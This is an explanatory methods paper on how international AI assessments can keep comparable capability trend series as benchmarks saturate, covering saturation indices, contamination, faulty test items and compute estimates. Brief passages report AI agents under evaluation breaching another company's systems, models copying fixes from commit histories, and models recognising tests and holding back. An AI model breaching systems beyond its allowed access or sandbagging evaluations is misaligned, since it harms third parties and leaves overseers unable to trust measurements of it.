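# How an international assessment can track frontier AI capability when benchmarks saturate

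## What an international assessment of AI capability must report each year

An international assessment of artificial intelligence is a report by scientists, mandated by many governments, on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how both are changing. The two that exist are the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and the reports of a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025. One question officials ask at every review is whether AI capability is rising faster or slower than it was last time.

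Climate science tracks change with an agreed quantity, the global average surface temperature in degrees above a nineteenth-century baseline. Several groups compute it independently, and a value for this year means the same thing as a value for 1990. AI has no equivalent measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the safety report, write that performance varies too much between tasks for a single metric to capture it easily, and that policymakers have to work from a "patchwork of benchmarks and sources". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) nevertheless reported in its Preliminary Report that improvement has not slowed and is "potentially accelerating". Whether the panel can drop the word "potentially" next year depends largely on whether it can plot the same quantities again.

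The safety report's second edition includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems still need detailed prompting and human review, whereas if it accelerates, they match human remote workers. The OECD's analysts consider all four scenarios plausible, so a government that wants to know which one is happening needs a measurement that would give a different result in each.

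### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, produce code and answer questions in many fields. This definition does not specify whether unreleased models count. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. A series restricted to released models would have left that result out. An assessment can include or exclude unreleased models, as long as it follows the same rule throughout the series.

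A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software-engineering problems. FrontierMath has new, unpublished problems written by mathematicians, and Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects.

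A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that nobody can tell them apart statistically. Suppose a teacher gives a class the same twenty-question times-table quiz every term. In the autumn the marks range from 6 to 17, and the quiz separates the pupils well. By the following summer nearly everyone gets 19 or 20, and the difference between those two marks is just a careless mistake. A pupil who has moved on to algebra gets the same perfect mark as one who has only just mastered the nine times table.

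Saturation hides detail, and it also distorts the trend line. As scores approach 100%, the curve has to flatten however fast the models are improving, so readers may wrongly conclude that progress is slowing. Moving to a harder benchmark can create the opposite illusion, because scores start near zero and have plenty of room to rise quickly. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were meant to be ones that models would fail, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. That is real progress, but the rise was so steep partly because of the difficulty level chosen for the test.

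Contamination means that test questions or answers, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. It can raise a score between two editions of an assessment with no matching rise in what the model can do. The first interim update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' text and the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the report's February 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues).

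A trend series is a set of values of one measure, published at intervals so that readers can compare them. The main difficulty is keeping the values comparable. Percentages from different benchmarks do not form a series, and neither do percentages from one benchmark if the evaluators let the models use a calculator only in the second year.

### The two assessments

The governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 mandated the safety report. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, had nearly 300 pages and 96 contributing experts, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to it. The second followed in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Nominees of over 30 countries and international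 organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN, comment on the drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. The second edition is narrower than the first. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of capability and leaves out subjects such as bias and copyright.

Bengio explains in the foreword to the October 2025 Key Update that the team publishes these updates between editions because the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. That update concentrates on areas where especially significant changes had occurred since January. This focus is sensible for a bulletin but risky for a series, because if writers chart only what has changed, progress will look fast in every update.

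The UN panel has a firmer legal basis and a stricter timetable. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, can add thematic briefs when they see a need, and may not cover military AI. The Assembly adopted these terms without a vote on 26 August 2025.

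The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its launch statement (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. The *Preliminary Report*'s web page links the next annual report to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Panel has already published a thematic brief between the two annual reports. Its press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an assessment of a single incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

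Under the resolution, the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms, including whether they continue, at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. So any series the panel starts now needs documentation good enough for another body to take it over.

The two assessments are also less independent than their separate mandates suggest. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers to the safety report, also sit on the panel, which cites the report as evidence. Agreement between the two about the pace of progress should therefore count for less than two independent findings would.

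### What they have charted so far

In three documents from October 2025 to July 2026, the two assessments plotted eight measures over time. Seven track what models can do. The eighth tracks an input to capability, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Measure | Safety report update, October 2025 | Safety report, February 2026 | UN Preliminary Report, July 2026 | Source credited for the data |
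|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Charted | Not charted | Charted | Scale AI (2025), Epoch AI (2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Charted | Charted | Not charted | Epoch AI |
| GPQA Diamond | In the text only | Charted | Charted | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath | Not charted | Charted | Charted (Tiers 1–3) | Epoch AI |
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | Not charted | Charted | Not charted | Epoch AI |
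| Training compute | Not charted | Charted | Not charted | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon | In the text only, at 50% success | Charted at 80% success | Charted, success rate not stated | METR, via Epoch AI in the UN report |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Not charted | Not charted | Charted | Epoch AI |

No measure appears as a chart in all three. Five appear in two of them and three appear once.

The time horizon comes closest to providing continuity, since all three documents report it in some form. It is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. The October update gives the figure for 50% success, while the February edition plots the figure for 80%. In the February text, the most capable systems reach just over two hours at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. The UN panel's July chart gives no rate. Its axis runs up to four hours,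 which suggests 50%, but a reader who wrongly assumes 80% and compares it with the February chart will see an increase in capability that did not happen.

GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath are the only benchmarks that appear in both the February edition and the July report, and both are approaching saturation. By July the best models were correctly answering about 95% of GPQA Diamond and 88% of FrontierMath's first three tiers. So the two benchmarks that come closest to forming a series in 2026 may be able to measure little further improvement in 2027.

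Neither assessment produces any of these numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results and data on AI models, supplied all or part of the data for seven of the eight measures. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, produced the time horizon. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, runs the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard that the October update used. The UN panel depends on outside data by design, because the General Assembly asked it to synthesise existing research rather than run tests.

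The continuity of an official series depends on organisations that have no obligation to the assessments. They can change a method, rescore old models or stop publishing at any time. When an assessment copies a chart from a live website, nobody can later reconstruct the version it used unless someone recorded the date. The UN panel's benchmark chart has two headings, one giving April 2026 as the end of the data and the other giving May.

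### What a series has to pass

Any measure that an assessment plans to report every year should pass six tests, which follow from the points above. If a measure fails any of them, the assessment should report which.

- It measures something policymakers care about. A percentage on a set of chemistry questions does not tell a labour ministry much, and Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use.
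- It has room above today's best model, enough to last for at least the next edition or two at the current rate of progress.
- Other people can repeat it. An outside group with access to the same models should get nearly the same value, which requires the publisher to state what tools the model had and how much computing power it could spend on each answer.
- It states its uncertainty, as a range beside the number.
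- It resists gaming. A developer should not be able to raise the value without raising the capability, and a model that recognises a test should not be able to lower it by holding back.
- Somebody can link it to its successor. When the method changes, enough models or tasks must have results under both the old method and the new one to place them on one scale.

An example from the February edition shows how much the test on uncertainty can matter. Bengio and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computing power needed for the same performance, has improved roughly two- to sixfold a year. Over four years, that compounds to a factor of 16 at the low end and almost 1,300 at the high end. A single figure from the middle of that range would hide this uncertainty. Yet both assessments mostly quote benchmark scores in their text as percentages without uncertainty ranges.

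Meeting one of these tests can make another harder to meet. The UN panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to avoid contamination, which helps against gaming but makes it harder for anyone else to repeat the measurement. Fixing the computing budget makes results repeatable, but models do better with more computing power when they are used, so a budget that was generous in 2025 may understate what a 2027 model can do. The panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not the model alone. That brings the measurement closer to what governments care about, but it adds more parts that can change from year to year.

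The candidate measures fall into five groups. The first and simplest is a single benchmark. The second is training compute and text-prediction error, which is how badly a model guesses the next piece of a text it has not seen. Neither depends on a set of exam questions. The third is the time horizon, which expresses capability as a length of human work. The fourth is an aggregate index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, uses roughly 40 benchmarks, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fifth is expert judgement, collected by a fixed protocol.

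Neither assessment has yet charted text-prediction error or expert judgement, but the February edition does include some expert forecasts. One forecast was a 50% chance that AI models would reach 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel reported a best score of 88% on FrontierMath's first three tiers.

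## Deciding whether a single benchmark can still be reported

A benchmark score is the measure of AI capability that takes the least work to publish, because somebody has usually run the test already. It is also the easiest to explain, but it goes out of date fastest. Before every edition, a series' maintainers must decide whether last year's benchmark still measures capability at the frontier.

Deciding whether a benchmark can still be reported takes four checks, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. Anyone with access to a public leaderboard can check for saturation in an afternoon. Checking for contamination requires experiments on the models, and finding faulty questions requires experts, often several per question. Tracing where the scores came from is quick, but only worth doing if the benchmark has passed the other checks. The assessment then keeps the benchmark, flags it (publishes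 it with a warning), or retires it.

However, one check can change the result of another. A question with a wrong answer key lowers the highest score that correct work can earn, so auditing the questions can reverse an earlier conclusion about saturation.

### How fast benchmarks fill up

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, went from useful to nearly saturated in under two years. Epoch AI measured the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55%, and by July 2026 the UN panel reported that the best models scored about 95%.

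FrontierMath's Tier 4, which contains research-level problems, saturated faster. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives its Tier 4 score as 98%.

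The table adds three more score rises, including the one on Humanity's Last Exam described earlier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's score on FrontierMath's easier tiers as 50%. The scores for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks that OpenAI promoted as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

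| Benchmark | Earlier score | Latest score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 55% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | About 95% (July 2026) | 21 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 45% (spring 2026) | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro, first half of 2026) | 88% (July 2026) | A few months, probably across a correction of the test |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |
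| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% (by July 2026) | 8 months |

Scores on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* rose in jumps. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%), GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and Astra then solved nearly all of them. The 13% score gave no indication that the tier would be nearly solved in about a year.

These speeds matter because the official assessments publish their main reports only about once a year. A benchmark on which the best model scores 50% when the writers choose it can be saturated before the next edition appears. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose about 2.3 points a month over 16 months. At that rate, it would pass 90% around the end of 2027, so the benchmark would be useful for one or two more editions. This linear forecast is crude, and Tier 4 shows which way it is likely to be wrong.

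### Measuring saturation

Most people judge saturation by eye, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate it. Its definition of saturation is close to the one given earlier, except that the ceiling is the highest score that seems attainable, which may be below 100%. The paper calls it stagnation when the top models' scores bunch together well below that ceiling. A new kind of model can end stagnation, as happened with the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026, conference slides on the study).

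Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1, and computing it takes five steps.

1. Take the five best scores on the leaderboard, written as fractions. Only the best, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, enter the formula.
2. Estimate the random error of each score. On a test with n questions, the standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/n), the same formula that pollsters use. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" number of questions, which by default is the square root of n.
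3. Combine the two errors into the standard error of the gap: square both, add them and take the square root.
4. Divide the gap, s₁ − s₅, by that standard error. Call the result R.
5. The index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the best and fifth-best scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the error.

The study sorts the results into five categories of saturation. An index of 0.9 or more is "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 is "high", 0.3 to 0.7 is "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 is "low", and anything smaller is "very low".

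Step 2 takes the square root of n to reduce the effect of benchmark size, which ranges in the study from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would look unsaturated almost regardless of how close the top models were.

It also has a large effect on small tests. Take a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%:

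| Step | Default (square root of n) | Full n |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 14.1 | 198 |
| Standard error of the gap | 8.9 points | 2.4 points |
| R, the gap divided by its error | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Saturation index | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Category | Very high | Moderate |

The default treats a 198-question exam as if it had 14 questions, each worth about seven points, so a two-point gap in scores means nothing. With all 198 questions counted, the gap means a little more, and the verdict drops two categories even though no model's score has changed.

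When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root of n to the full n in their saturation index, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore useful for deciding which of twenty benchmarks to worry about first, but unreliable for deciding whether any one of them has passed a saturation threshold.

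An ordinary significance test works better for the second purpose. The study's test treats the top models as statistically alike if the gap between them is smaller than 1.96 standard errors. In the example, that threshold is 4.7 points even with the full n, so a two-point gap is not significant under either setting. A benchmark can therefore have "moderate" saturation on the index even when its scores do not distinguish the top five models. Separating 95% from 93% with this test would take about 1,080 questions. That calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. An evaluator who has the individual answers can compare the models question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error.

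The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum. Five models that all score around 30% would get a value near 1, even though the test leaves plenty of room for higher scores. Anyone using the index has to check separately how close the top score is to the maximum.

How saturated a benchmark appears also depends on the scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family. With the default formula, this lowers the saturation index from about 0.85 to about 0.5. An assessment could try a stricter rule like this before dropping a benchmark, though the new scores would start a separate series because they measure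 reliability.

### What predicts saturation

To find out which benchmarks last, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 documents in which major developers reported results between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. They then added widely cited benchmarks and some to fill gaps, for a total of 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each, such as its age, size, language and answer format.

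Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is modest and not statistically significant on its own. The finding about size is partly a result of the method, because having more questions reduces the error in the formula and so lowers the index. The practical advice to favor larger tests still holds, since they can resolve smaller differences.

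Several popular safeguards against saturation made no visible difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks saturated less than others of similar age.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to support the finding that has attracted attention, that private test sets gave no protection. Even if keeping questions secret halved the rate of high saturation, from 48% to 24%, a sample of four would still contain two or more highly saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time. Keeping questions private may therefore still help, but secrecy alone can't be counted on, because models can master a kind of problem without seeing the particular questions.

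### Checking for contamination

Contamination raises a score because the model recalls leaked answers instead of working them out. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model correctly answers a fraction p of unseen questions and a fraction q of leaked ones, its measured score is (1 − c)p + cq, which is c(q − p) higher than it would be without the leak.

If 20% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, a model that would score 60% without the leak but answers 95% of leaked questions correctly will score 67%. The trend is harder to interpret than the level. If the model's real ability stays at 60% for a year while the leaked share grows from 10% to 30%, its measured score rises from 63.5% to 70.5% even though the model has not improved. A leak of constant size makes real progress look smaller, because remembering an answer helps less once a model can work it out. With 20% of questions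 leaked throughout, a real improvement from 40% to 80% appears as a rise from 51% to 83%, which understates the gain by eight points.

Leaks that grow over time are probably more common, since copies and discussions of a popular test accumulate online. Some benchmarks contain leaked questions from the start. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of how well language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to, found that 38% reuse questions from existing benchmarks or exams.

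Evaluators have three main ways to detect contamination from scores alone. One is to write a twin of the benchmark, a set of new questions that follow the same specification and that people find equally hard. If a model does clearly worse on the twin, it probably memorized some of the original questions. But detecting a five-point drop from a score of around 80% takes about 490 questions in each set.

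OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI held some back, so scores on the two sets can be compared to check for a leak. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones, which looks like a leak. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of those OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 were held out, so the gap there would have had to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. The check could have detected wholesale memorisation, but not a leak that raised the score by five points.

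Evaluators can also sort questions by date. A model cannot have memorised a question that appeared after its training data ended, so a sudden drop in accuracy at that date is evidence of contamination. Evaluators must rule out that the newer questions are simply harder, and they must keep adding questions because every new model has a later cut-off. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham of Epoch AI, presents an extreme version of this approach, with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. When Epoch chose the problems, there were no known solutions that could have leaked, but this guarantee ends for each problem once somebody publishes a solution.

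The remaining method is to reword the questions, for instance by changing names, numbers or the order of the options. Memorised answers then fail, while a model that understands the question should still answer it correctly. However, models also get reworded questions wrong for other reasons. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the top models lost about ten points on average when they had to be consistent across close variants, even though the prompts were new. A ten-point drop after rewording is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless the evaluator also rewords questions that the model cannot have seen and finds a smaller drop.

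Questioning a model directly can give stronger evidence of memorization than any comparison of scores. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a software repository and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check whether the model's change to the code fixes the bug. The tasks come from 12 public repositories, where anyone can read the original human fix. The safety report's October 2025 update had already cited suspicious word-for-word overlap. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a direct test, in which GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns per task trying to get models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal what they remembered. All of them could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the task for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's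 identification number to give details of both.

That shows exposure but does not measure how many points it added to the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the top score had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination may not explain all 31 solutions, but it could have distorted the score by as much as the score rose in those six months.

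Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, and none of these methods would reveal this.

### Checking for faulty questions

A fault can make a test too hard, as when a wrong answer key fails correct work, or too easy, as when lax grading passes bad work. Faults that make a test too hard create a false ceiling on scores, and models that have reached it look as if they have stopped improving.

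OpenAI took the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one task's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

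The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it applies only to tasks that o3, a strong model, had trouble with. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of those 82 can be solved from the description, a model that works correctly could score at most about 84%. The top score was already 80.9%, so progress may have appeared to slow because models were running out of solvable tasks. The true number of faulty tasks is probably higher, because the audit left out tasks that o3 passed easily and so would have missed any whose tests accept bad solutions.

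OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, it audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

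Yet the best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix, which the human reviewers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public record of every change to the code. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after discovering this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

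Questions written by experts can be just as faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, most of them probably real. In June, Epoch released a second version, which corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4 and removed another 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The update addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

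These errors affect how to interpret the rise from 50% to 88% on Tiers 1–3. If a third of the original problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored about two-thirds on the first version, so the 88% almost certainly comes from the corrected version. Part of the 38-point rise is then due to the corrections, and only testing the same models on both versions can show how much. An assessment that compares the two scores directly will overstate progress in the first half of 2026.

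Physics has a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 32% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. In September, *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) noted that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better on CritPt. By the definition above, CritPt looks like a case of stagnation, but the low scores were partly the fault of the tests. When Sous and co-authors had physicists at Yale audit the field's leading benchmarks, they found broken evaluations, and after re-grading, the benchmarks were close to saturation. A government that saw only the original scores could conclude that physics is still well out of reach. The audit is also a reason for caution about still relying on Humanity's Last Exam, the one benchmark in the table above with plenty of room left.

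Few assessments could pay for five or six engineers per question. The Stanford AI Lab developed a cheaper first step that uses the pattern of answers across many models. For example, a question is suspicious if strong models get it wrong and weak models get it right. The method ranks questions by how odd their pattern is. A language model reviews them before experts check the most suspicious ones. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the top-ranked questions were flawed.

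An assessment can also use other people's audits. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Each review gives one of three verdicts: verified, flawed, or not enough information. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed", although Epoch had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at only 5–10%. The programme is useful because it covers many benchmarks in one format. But Epoch also writes benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and supplies most of the data that the two international assessments chart. An assessment should get a second opinion on any benchmark that Epoch owns.

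### Checking where the scores came from

A model's score on a benchmark depends on how the test is run. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because those who publish scores often do not disclose their prompts or settings.

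Small choices in how a benchmark is run can together change a model's score. In an Epoch analysis covered by The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the settings. The choice of company hosting the model caused the widest swings, according to The Decoder. Some scores mostly reflect formatting. Three older models got between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would earn 25%, because they did not give their answers in the form the grading program expected.

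Scores on agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes back the results. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made major changes to its scaffold, test environments and token limits, which cap how much text a model can read and write, and scores rose significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from after the upgrade. The safety report's second edition, which charts Epoch's SWE-bench Verified data, came out that same month. Extending that chart with values from Epoch's current graph would count gains from a better scaffold as progress in the models.

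Evaluators do not all run the same tasks. Epoch runs 484 of the 500, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that leaving out its 16 tasks changes the score by about a tenth of a point, but readers can know this only because Epoch publishes the details.

For each score, an assessment should record who ran the test, the date, the benchmark version, the tools and token limit, and the number of runs. Scores in one series should come from one evaluator using one set-up. If no other figure exists, a developer's own can appear beside the series, labelled as such. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on the questions that passed the audit.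 The second score is especially useful for checking a trend, because if both scores change by the same amount over a year, faulty questions probably did not cause the change.

### Keep, flag or retire

Assessors should write down their rule for whether to keep reporting a benchmark before they see the year's scores, because afterwards they will be strongly tempted to keep a dramatic chart. A workable rule is to compare the size of each problem in the benchmark with the size of the change they want to report.

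- **Keep** the benchmark if the top score is well below the estimated ceiling (100% minus the share of questions that correct work cannot pass) and no known leak or fault could account for much of the change since the last edition.
- **Flag** it if there is a problem whose effect the assessment can state in points. The warning belongs on the chart itself, where people who copy the chart will copy the warning too.
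- **Retire** it if the top score is within the margin of error of the estimated ceiling and the leading models are inseparable, or if leaks and faults could account for the whole change.

The evidence up to December 2026 gives these results:

| Benchmark | Deciding evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best models at about 95% | Retire |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45%, so room remains, but doubts about physics questions | Flag |
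| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 88%, and 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors before June 2026 | Flag, and start a new series from the corrected version |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98%, and Epoch has declared it saturated | Retire |
| SWE-bench Verified | Known leaks, and faults in at least 16% of tasks | Retire |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3%, with about 30% of tasks broken | Do not adopt |

The decision to retire GPQA Diamond is the least certain of the retirement decisions because it rests on the top score alone. An assessment with access to the full leaderboard should run the significance test on the top five before confirming the decision.

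When the assessment retires a benchmark, it stops adding points to the chart. It should keep the old values in print, with the last date and the reason for stopping. For a sound benchmark, the last value shows that models now answer this kind of question about as well as the test can measure. Retired tests also remain useful for placing weaker models when an aggregate index combines them with harder ones. The last value on a faulty benchmark should not be presented as evidence of what models can do. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a test with known faults the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled. They also warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in AI governance are especially vulnerable, since officials often cannot update them as fast as the tests become outdated. A mandate would do better to specify the rule and leave the names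 of the benchmarks to an annex that the assessment can revise each year.

Choosing a replacement deserves as much care as deciding to retire a benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after a contamination check found fewer and milder leaks than in SWE-bench Verified, but it only later audited SWE-Bench Pro's tasks for faults. An assessment that had followed the advice in February would have needed another coding benchmark by July. It would be safer to first audit a sample of the new benchmark's tasks, including some that models pass, and to run the old and new tests side by side for at least one edition.

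## Reporting training compute and text-prediction error

Benchmarks saturate as models approach the maximum score. Training compute has no such limit, since a developer can always run more chips for longer. Text-prediction error cannot fall to zero, because even an ideal model could not predict text perfectly, but nobody knows how low it can go. An assessment could therefore track either measure for years without writing a new test.

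However, neither training compute nor text-prediction error measures what a model can do. Compute measures an input to training, and prediction error measures the result of only the first stage of training. Their relationship to capability can change even while both trends look smooth.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute by counting operations:

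FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Software splits text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

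Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Meta reported 38–43% utilisation for this model and about 30.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second. Multiplying these figures gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 10–25% more than the count from parameters and tokens, which is close agreement for two calculations with different inputs. The excess probably comes from restarts and work outside the main training run.

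Most leading developers don't disclose enough for either calculation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without giving its size, hardware or training compute. Estimators must infer a model's size from its price and speed, or the number of chips from reports about a data centre. If the parameter and token counts are each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7.

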